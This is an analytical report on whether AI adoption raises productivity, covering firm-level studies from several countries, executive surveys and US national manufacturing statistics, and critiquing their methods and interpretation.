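In the abstract of the April 2025 version, a Census Bureau working paper, McElheran and colleagues wrote that they "find causal evidence of J-curve-shaped returns". They also gave the large loss as "over 60 percentage points" and called it "still plausible". In the July 2025 version, they dropped the causal claim from the abstract and correctly converted the same coefficient, −0.587, into a loss of 44%. They wrote there that they do not aim for "definitive 'causal' estimates" but want to add to a "collage of evidence".

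The December version repeats this caution, but its conclusion still says that early AI adoption "robustly causes" productivity losses in the short run. The older abstract also still appeared in 2026, including in the American Economic Association's programme for a January conference session, *AI and Productivity* (2026), and in the notice for a May seminar at Stanford.

The 60-point figure also appears in an MIT Sloan article, which presents it as the short-run effect of AI after a correction for selection bias but doesn't mention that it applies to a small group of plants. A manager who read only that article might expect AI to cut a typical factory's productivity by more than half, although the losses were 1% to 2% in the study's comparisons of ordinary plants and firms.

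## What do studies of other countries and of large firms find?

Studies of European firms and of large American companies mostly link AI to higher productivity, unlike the small losses at American factories. The main estimates are gains of 4% for firms in the European Union (EU) and 5% for firms in Italy, and about one percentage point of extra growth a year at American public companies. However, most of this research pools manufacturers with service firms, and some of it counts cloud computing or data analytics as AI.

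### Twelve thousand European firms

The 4% estimate comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank. They linked an annual survey of about 12,000 firms in the EU and 800 in the United States, all outside finance, to company accounts. They estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average, with the largest gains in medium and large firms, and did not reduce employment in the short run. At the hypothetical plant with value added of $150,000 per worker, that gain would be worth $6,000 per worker.

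Productive firms may adopt AI sooner, so the researchers used an instrumental variable. They matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector that were similar in size, investment, innovation, management and outside finance. They used the share of those American firms with AI to predict whether the European firm would have it. In a column quoted in Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, they argue that American firms face different institutions and rules, so their use of AI should not depend on conditions in Europe.

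To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose one group of European firms resembles American firms of which 50% use AI, and a second group resembles American firms of which 30% do. AI use is 10 percentage points higher in the first European group than in the second, and labour productivity is 0.4% higher. If AI is the only reason for the productivity gap, using AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 0.4% / 0.10 = 4%. But if other differences between the groups explain the whole gap, the true effect is zero.

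Such a difference is likely because a well-managed, innovative European firm is matched with similar American firms, which probably use more AI. The instrument therefore partly measures how well managed and innovative the European firm is, which affects its productivity with or without AI. Controls solve this problem only if they capture those qualities, and the ones that Aldasoro and colleagues list in their introduction are country, sector, year and financial variables. The researchers also checked that the matched European and American firms are nearly identical on average, but this doesn't help because a closer match makes the instrument reflect the European firm's own qualities more.

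Changes that affect both continents could also bias the result. If an industry moves to cloud software everywhere while it adopts AI, the estimated effect of AI will include the benefits of cloud software. Competition could instead make the estimate too low, since American firms that gain from AI may take sales from their European rivals.

The survey also asks about "big data analytics and AI" together. In 2025, 46% of EU firms said they used these technologies (Revoltella, Weiss and Wolski, *Europe's position in the global AI landscape*). Eurostat's survey, which asks about AI alone, found that only 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used it in 2024 (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026, *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*). AI spread quickly between the two surveys, but many of the 46% were probably using analytics without AI. Part of the 4% may therefore come from analytics,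 which was also associated with higher sales in American plants.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the gain to capital deepening because employment did not fall. But constant employment is equally compatible with a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). With α at one third, capital deepening could explain the whole 4% only if adopters' capital per worker rose by about 12%, which seems a lot for a technology that is mostly software. Capital deepening alone would leave TFP unchanged, but Revoltella and her colleagues, who also worked on the larger study, estimate that big data and AI added 0.34 percentage points to the EU's TFP growth between 2019 and 2025, about 12% of the total.

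Revoltella and colleagues say that productivity gains are greater in high-tech manufacturing, where AI complements expensive equipment and structured processes. This fits the American finding that continuous-flow plants gained more from predictive analytics. But we can't tell from this how much an ordinary manufacturer gained, because the 4% average covers all the industries in the survey.

Small firms were also less likely to use AI. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 24% used it, compared with 45% of those with more than 250. heise's *Economically significant* reports that small firms often lack the resources and expertise. Training may increase the gains, though perhaps only slightly. According to Slashdot's summary, each extra percentage point of spending on training amplified AI's effect by 5.9%, which, taken literally, would turn a 4% gain into one of about 4.2%.

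### Italian, French and Irish firms before and after adoption

Several European studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change at firms that adopted AI with the change at other firms over the same period. If value added per worker rises by 12% at adopters and by 7% at other firms, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if it would have grown equally in both groups without AI.

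In Italy, Ropele and Tagliabracci used a Bank of Italy survey of firms with at least 50 employees, about half of them industrial. In the third quarter of 2024, about 11% said that AI was important to their activities and that they were adopting it, while a third said it was not important. The researchers compared these two groups and estimated

ln(value added per employee) = β × (adopter, after 2022) + controls + firm constant + error.

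They also allowed for changes that affected a whole sector or region in a given year. They found that AI raised value added per employee by 5.2%, with no significant change in total employment or labour costs per employee.

The survey question makes this result hard to interpret. It gave cloud computing and robotics as examples of AI, and the researchers did not control for other digital investment. The Italian government had offered tax incentives for it since 2017, so some of the gain may come from ordinary robots or software. The question also had no separate option for firms that used AI but found it unimportant. A manufacturer with a disappointing inspection system might have answered "not important". That would have put it in the comparison group and made AI look better.

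The survey also had no question about when firms adopted AI. Ropele and Tagliabracci treated all adopters as if they had started in 2023, so some of the years they counted as before adoption probably include AI use.

The 5.2% is also unusual because the estimate controls for each firm's sales, assets and number of workers. It measures how much more value added a firm gets from the same sales, assets and staff. The hypothetical plant, which ships $40 million of goods, would achieve this gain by spending $780,000 less on materials, energy and services while shipping the same amount. Less scrap and lower energy use could produce such a gain, but so could the fall in European energy prices after 2022, if adopters used more energy than other firms in their sector.

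French firms that adopted AI grew, but showed little sign of higher output per worker. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) compares 232 French firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that did not. After adoption, sales rose by about 5% relative to the other firms, but so did employment. Sales per worker therefore hardly changed, although the margins of error are wide enough to include a gain or loss of a few per cent.

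The French data also show why researchers need a before-and-after comparison. Adopters had labour productivity of €83,000 per worker, compared with €69,000 at other firms. A simple comparison would attribute the whole 20% gap to AI, although adopters also had three times as many workers and a much larger share of engineers.

French manufacturers used AI mainly in production, and in firms that did so, employment grew even in occupations with many tasks that AI could do. This suggests that the firms were expanding, but AI may not have been the cause. Aghion and colleagues warn that demand could have risen at the same time as firms adopted AI. Their panel also includes only firms with data for every year from 2014 to 2022, so it leaves out any that adopted AI and then closed. The AI they studied predates generative AI.

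Siedschlag and Duran (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, found that average productivity gains from AI in Ireland between 2013 and 2024 were small, delayed and short-lived. Gains were larger and more lasting at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security. They were also larger with robotic process automation, which is software that carries out repetitive office tasks. None of these uses is on the shop floor, so the Irish results offer little support for a productivity gain in factories.

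Ropele and Tagliabracci cite a study of German firms by Czarnitzki and colleagues (2023) as evidence that AI can raise productivity. But the Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff*, which covers Canadian firms before ChatGPT's release, urges caution about claims that AI raises productivity in the short term.

### AI staff at American public companies

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures a company's investment in AI by the share of its workers with AI skills, which range from machine learning to generative AI and agents. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used a similar measure, based on workers' résumés and job advertisements.

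Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, finds that companies whose share of AI staff grew faster by one standard deviation had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker from 2018 to 2024, and 7.5 points more growth in TFP. Both are roughly one extra point a year.

According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and industry or pandemic shocks do not explain the result. This makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison, but it is still a correlation. A new and better management team might hire AI specialists and also improve the company in other ways.

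The estimate covers public companies of all kinds, including those that sell software, so it does not show how much manufacturers gained. It is also not directly comparable with the European estimates, because the 4% is the effect of having AI at all, while the 6.2 points reflect a difference in how quickly companies built up their AI staff.

The TFP result also conflicts with the European explanation. If capital deepening had caused the American gain, sales per worker would have grown more than TFP, but TFP grew more. Babina and colleagues instead attribute the gain to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm efficiently. In a factory, this could take the form of a system that links each defect to the machine settings that produced it.

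They measured organisation capital by analysing job descriptions. About 58% of AI jobs involved building it, compared with 31% of other jobs, and the productivity gains came mainly from those AI jobs. Babina adds that the gains build up over several years and are especially large at companies that began with little organisation capital. The gradual build-up resembles the J-curve. However, a job description shows what an employer wanted a worker to build, and the finished system may be less useful than intended.

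Babina, He and Jiang found no such gains in the previous decade. Companies may have needed those years to learn how to use AI, but the technology also improved greatly, and the change in results does not show which mattered more.

Counting AI staff misses firms that buy AI from others, such as a factory that buys an AI inspection system but has no AI specialists. Aghion and colleagues found that most French adopters used ready-made software. In the review *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), Babina warns that measures of in-house development and of outsourced AI can lead to different conclusions.

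*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) makes a simpler comparison, grouping large companies by how deeply they had adopted AI between 2016 and 2025. Deeper adoption did not consistently go with higher revenue per employee. This is weak evidence against a gain, because revenue per employee varies for many reasons unrelated to AI. The study also suggests that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive employees may find AI more attractive.

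### Chinese listed companies

Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, ask why AI helps some companies more than others. They studied Chinese listed companies, both manufacturers and others, from 2016 to 2022. They scored each company's AI capability from its statements about strategy, its hiring and its AI assets.

They also scored how ready each technical field was for AI, using patents. If many patents in a field also fall into an AI category, the field counts as ready. A company's readiness R is the average across the fields in which it holds patents. In simplified form, the model is

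productivity = β₁ × AI + β₂ × R + β₃ × (AI × R) + controls + error.

One more unit of AI capability therefore changes productivity by β₁ + β₃R. Zeng and colleagues found that β₃ is positive, so AI brings larger gains in fields that are ready for it. Gains were limited in fields that were unprepared or already obsolete. The extra benefit came mainly from progress in the field as a whole rather than from companies moving into more promising fields.

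This could explain some of the differences between manufacturers. A company whose products are easy to inspect with existing vision models can build on others' work, while one with an unusual chemical process may have to develop its own methods. But patents record inventions, which may take years to reach a production line.

The researchers also used local government policies on AI as an instrumental variable, and the results held. This is only partly reassuring, because a city that promotes AI may also subsidise equipment or improve its data networks, either of which could raise productivity directly.

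### What executives perceive

Executive surveys are more up to date than company accounts, but they record opinions. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives, mostly at American firms, between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives thought AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026.

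The researchers also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated productivity from the answers. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 0.6% and the number of workers by 0.2%, for example, revenue per worker rose by about 0.4%. This calculation gave smaller gains for 2025:

- about 0.8% in high-skill services, including finance
- about 0.4% in manufacturing, as in construction and low-skill services

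Baslandze and colleagues think perceived gains are larger than what the researchers call "measured" gains because revenue takes time to respond and does not yet reflect better quality. Another possibility is that executives notice the hours AI saves on a task but not that the staff then do something less valuable. The "measured" gains also depend on executives' guesses about how much revenue AI brought in.

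The revenue-based figure could be too low for a factory because it misses savings on materials and energy. But the gains were most closely linked to AI investments meant to improve products or reach customers, so much of the 0.4% may not come from changes on the factory floor.

Little of the gain came from capital deepening, partly because many firms pay for AI through subscriptions, which count as running costs. Baslandze and colleagues report that managers in an international survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) also reported small effects so far and expected larger ones.

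### The results side by side

The table includes the American census data for comparison. "SD" stands for one standard deviation more AI.

| Study | Country and years | Manufacturers | What counts as AI | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU, five years | Part of the sample | Big data analytics or AI | Instrument: AI use at similar American firms | Labour productivity up 4% |
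| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italy, 2016–2024 | About half, with other industry | AI, with cloud computing and robotics as examples | Before and after, against other firms | Value added per employee up 5.2% |
| Aghion and colleagues | France, 2014–2023 | Part of the sample | AI in any of seven functions | Before and after, against other firms | Sales and employment each up about 5% |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Ireland, 2013–2024 | Not studied alone | AI use, by purpose | Before and after, against similar firms | Small, delayed and short-lived gains |
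| Babina and colleagues | US public companies, 2018–2024 | Part of the sample | Share of workers with AI skills | Growth compared across companies | Sales per worker up 6.2 points per SD |
| Zeng and colleagues | Chinese listed companies, 2016–2022 | Part of the sample | Company statements, hiring and AI assets | Panel, with local policy as an instrument | Larger gains in fields ready for AI |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US, 2025 | Reported separately | AI investment | Executives' estimates | Revenue per worker up about 0.4% in manufacturing |
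| McElheran and colleagues | US, 2012–2017 | All | Particular AI technologies | Firms compared with themselves | Value added for given inputs down 1.9% per SD |

### How the same technology can show gains and losses

A study that ignores firms' other digital investment can report a gain from AI when the true effect is a loss. Suppose new sensors and cloud software raise productivity by 10%, and 60% of AI adopters have them, compared with 25% of other firms. Adopters will then be 3.5% more productive on average even if AI has no effect (10% × (0.60 − 0.25)). If AI lowers productivity by 1.5%, the study will still report a gain of 2%. The Italian estimate is especially open to this problem. In the American plant data, AI's apparent advantage shrank once the researchers controlled for computers and cloud spending.

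Such controls can also make estimates of AI's effect too low. If a plant bought cloud storage only to run its AI, some of the benefit from that storage is part of AI's effect, and holding cloud spending constant leaves it out.

The measured effect also depends on how long a firm has used AI. In a hypothetical case, AI lowers productivity by 2% in its first year, has no effect in the second and raises it by 4% from the third year on.

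| Share of adopters in year 1 / year 2 / later | Average effect |
|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | −0.8% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | +2.0% |

Two studies of identical firms could reach opposite conclusions if they measured results at different times after adoption. The American losses appeared by 2017, when few manufacturers had used AI for long, and Babina, He and Jiang found gains only in later years. Timing does not explain all the differences, however, because French sales per worker had hardly changed several years after adoption, and the Irish gains faded.

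The studies also cover different kinds of AI. A machine-learning controller needs sensors, safety checks and changes to the production line, and its mistakes reduce output. Marketing software or a chatbot is easier to install, and a firm can abandon it without stopping a machine. The average effect across all firms may therefore be positive because of office uses, even if production uses have not yet raised productivity.

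Firm size has an effect in the same direction, because AI has economies of scale. The European gains were largest in medium and large firms, and the American study of AI staff covers only public companies. However, the average American plant in the 2021 survey had about 170 workers, more than many medium-sized European firms, so size alone probably does not explain the losses at the American plants.

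Studies of whole companies can also capture gains that plant data do not show, such as gains from better product design, pricing or sales planning at headquarters. The small makers of AI-enabled medical devices that Shermatov and colleagues studied may have had gains of this kind.

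## Do national manufacturing statistics show an effect?

US national statistics don't yet show a clear productivity gain from AI in manufacturing. Factories there produced only about 5% more per hour worked in 2026 than in 2007. But a gain of the size found in studies of firms would be too small to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of the data.

### Output per hour since 1990

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes growth in manufacturing output per hour by business cycle. The table compares it with growth in output per hour for all nonfarm business, which makes up about three quarters of the economy. The nonfarm business figures come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

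| Period | Manufacturing, % a year | All nonfarm business, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2001 | 3.7 | – |
| 2001–2007 | 4.7 | – |
| 2007–2019 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2025 | 0.4 | – |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | – | 2.2 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

US manufacturing output per hour roughly doubled between 1990 and 2007, then almost stopped growing. In the third quarter of 2026, it was still nearly 3% below its early 2011 peak. It was only 0.6% above its 2017 average, compared with 21.9% for nonfarm business, so growth in overall US productivity is weak evidence of growth in factory productivity.

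AI can't explain why productivity growth stopped, because few manufacturers used it even in 2017. Productivity growth picked up to 1.8% in 2025, as output rose and hours fell. But output per hour fell at an annual rate of 3.6% in the last quarter of that year and grew at a rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

BLS warns that the manufacturing and nonfarm business series are not directly comparable. Nonfarm business output is based on gross domestic product, a measure of value added. Manufacturing output is the value of what the sector sells outside the sector, without subtracting the electricity and services it buys, so some of the energy savings that machine-learning controllers are meant to bring would not show up in the manufacturing series.

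Britain's official productivity figures depend on how hours are counted. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.5% higher than a year earlier and 8.8% higher than in 2019. These figures use a new method of counting hours. The old method, based on a labour survey, recorded more hours and so gave slower productivity growth. The British figures cover the whole economy, so they can't be used to compare British factories with American ones.

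### How large an effect would be

Growth in a sector's productivity is roughly the average of growth at its firms, weighted by how much each firm produces. Suppose firms employing 15% of manufacturing workers adopt AI, and each gains 4%, as in the main estimate for European firms. If these firms also produce 15% of the sector's output, its productivity rises by

0.15 × 4% = 0.6%.

Spread over five years, that is 0.12 percentage points a year. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

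| Share of workers at firms that adopt AI | Effect at each firm | Effect on the sector after five years | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −2% | −0.3% | −0.06 points |
| 15% | +4% | +0.6% | +0.12 points |
| 50% | +4% | +2% | +0.4 points |
| 50% | +20% | +10% | +1.9 points |

Firms that adopt AI are often more productive to begin with, so their share of output may exceed their share of workers. If adopters with 15% of the sector's workers produced 20% of its output, a 4% productivity gain at those firms would raise the sector's productivity by 0.8%. This calculation assumes that other firms neither learn from the adopters nor lose sales to them.

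Growth normally varies from year to year by much more than 0.12 points. In BLS's figures for 2012 to 2024, growth over the four quarters of a year ranged from −2.8% to 2.0%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. If each year's growth is independent of the last, a five-year average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, or six times the effect in the example. Only the effect in the last case in the table would be easy to see.

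Revisions are a further problem. In March 2026, BLS put manufacturing productivity growth over the year to the first quarter of 2025 at 0.5%. The figure is now 1.2%, mainly because BLS lowered its estimates of hours worked. The annualised growth rate for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 2.4% to 2.9% in a single update.

BLS plans to release revised figures on December 8, 2026, and the revision will probably be larger. BLS bases its quarterly figures for manufacturing output on data from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Chinn (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant* that the Fed's annual revision in November cut the rise in factory output since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%. BLS had already published its third-quarter figures, which showed output per hour 2.1% higher than in early 2025. If BLS lowers its output figures by the full amount of the Fed's cut and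 hours stay the same, that increase will shrink to about 0.7%.

### Which industries account for the recent gains

Comparing industries can reveal more than a national total because AI use differs so much between them. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, combines the Chicago Fed's quarterly productivity data for each industry with the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey.

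They first calculated how much each industry contributed to national productivity growth:

contribution = industry's share of value added × its productivity growth.

For example, an industry with 10% of value added and 3% growth contributes 0.3 percentage points. The study compared average yearly contributions in 2010–2019 with those from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, when generative AI was spreading.

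National growth rose from about 1.2% to 2.5% a year. Four industries contributed the most in the later period: retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate and leasing. They had also led in the 2010s, but their contributions nearly doubled on average.

To see how widely the gains were shared, Çakır Melek and Miller ranked detailed industries from the lowest contribution to the highest and added up the contributions in that order. The running total stayed at or below zero until they had included industries producing about 64% of the economy's value added. Gains and losses in those industries cancelled out, so the rest of the economy accounted for all the net growth. Growth had been more evenly spread in the 2010s.

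The researchers then looked for a link with AI in two ways.

| What they compared with AI use | Difference per percentage point more firms using AI | Share of the variation between industries that AI use explains |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | 0.2 points a year | 19% |
| Change in contribution to national growth since the 2010s | 0.004 points a year | 3% |

Industries that used more AI grew faster, but AI use barely predicts which ones contributed most to the national acceleration. One reason is that a small industry adds little to the national total even if it grows quickly. Another may be that some industries with high AI use were already growing quickly. They would strengthen AI use's link to growth but not its link to acceleration, which is the change in growth since the 2010s. Çakır Melek and Miller also caution that causation may run both ways, since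 fast-growing industries may adopt AI sooner.

The 3% measures how much of the difference in acceleration between industries AI explains, not how much of the acceleration AI caused. If AI had raised growth by the same amount in every industry, it would have contributed to the acceleration without explaining any of those differences. However, *AI Economic Indicators* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) shows little sign of such a general gain, as total factor productivity (TFP) growth for the American economy as a whole has not departed from recent levels.

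The AI explanation fits manufacturing poorly. Manufacturing's contribution to national growth rose by more than the information industry's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI. Makers of nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals, went from a small or negative contribution to a clearly positive one.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because an industry's contribution rises even if its productivity merely stops falling. In the BLS series, manufacturing output per hour fell by about 0.3% a year in 2010–2019 and rose by about 0.6% a year between late 2022 and mid-2025. The growth rate improved by almost a percentage point, but growth is still slow. It may already have ended among makers of nondurable goods, whose output per hour fell by 0.7% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

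### What else moves the figures

A sector's productivity can change even if each plant's productivity stays the same. Suppose half of all hours are worked in plants whose products are worth $200 per hour of work, and half in plants whose products are worth $100, for an average of $150. If 5% of all hours move from the lower-value plants to the higher-value ones, the average rises 3.3%, to $155.

Plant closures can also raise average productivity. If nine plants each produce $100 an hour and a tenth of the same size produces $60, the average is $96. When the tenth plant closes, the average rises 4.2%, to $100, even though the surviving plants work as before and the country makes fewer goods.

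According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour was lower in 2025 than in 2019 in 54 of 80 detailed manufacturing industries, even though it rose by about 1% in the sector as a whole. Annual changes ranged from a 6.3% fall in beverages to a 5.5% rise in computers and related equipment. Because industries differ this much, the sector total could easily hide a benefit from AI in one of them.

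Some of these numbers are uncertain because BLS doesn't yet have full census data for 2024 and 2025, so it estimates each industry's output from past relationships with the Fed's figures. Output fell in 17 of 20 broad industries in 2025 according to the industry release, but total manufacturing output rose by 1.0% according to the sector release. Both can be true only if the three growing industries outweighed the other 17, which seems unlikely because two of the three grew by 0.3% or less.

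Changes in capacity use can be particularly easy to mistake for a gain from AI. A plant might have 80 production workers and 20 supervisors, planners and technicians. If orders rise by 25%, it hires 20 more production workers but needs no more of the other staff. Output rises by 25% and employment by 20%, so output per worker rises by 4.2%, about the gain that the European study attributes to AI. In a recession, a plant with a useful new model may look less productive because it has kept its technicians while orders fell.

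Measured output also rises when statisticians adjust prices for better quality, even if the factories work as before. Computers are the extreme case. BLS reports that output per hour in making computers and related equipment grew by 13.0% a year from 1987 to 2025, despite a slight decline between 2007 and 2019. That implies growth of about 24% a year before 2007. Most of this growth probably came from better computers rather than from workers assembling more of them per hour. This industry may therefore explain part of the fast growth in manufacturing productivity before 2007 and part of the slowdown afterwards.

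### Making equipment for AI

Demand for AI hardware can raise output per worker even in factories that use no AI. Data centres need servers, cooling systems, transformers and generators, and the factories that make them now have full order books. Output per worker in these factories can rise because they use their capacity better, switch to more valuable products or make more powerful servers.

In *U.S. manufacturing's rebound is lopsided*, Brown (2026) describes a recovery concentrated in industries that benefit from the AI and energy boom. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, calculated that American manufacturers added a net 40,000 jobs in the year to September 2026. Advanced manufacturing, which includes computers, machinery, chemicals and transport equipment, added 56,000, while the rest of the sector lost 16,000. Levanon attributes the gains to industries that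 make equipment for AI and energy and to those most affected by companies moving production back to the United States.

Productivity is similarly divided. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, BLS found these changes:

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durable goods, including computers and machinery | +3.8% | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Nondurable goods, including food and chemicals | −1.4% | −0.7% | −0.7% |

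We would expect this pattern if strong demand for equipment were raising productivity, but it could also appear if makers of durable goods were getting more out of AI in their own plants. The totals cannot separate the two explanations, because a server factory may both make equipment for AI and use AI to inspect it. Plant data could help by letting researchers compare server factories that use AI with equally busy ones that don't.
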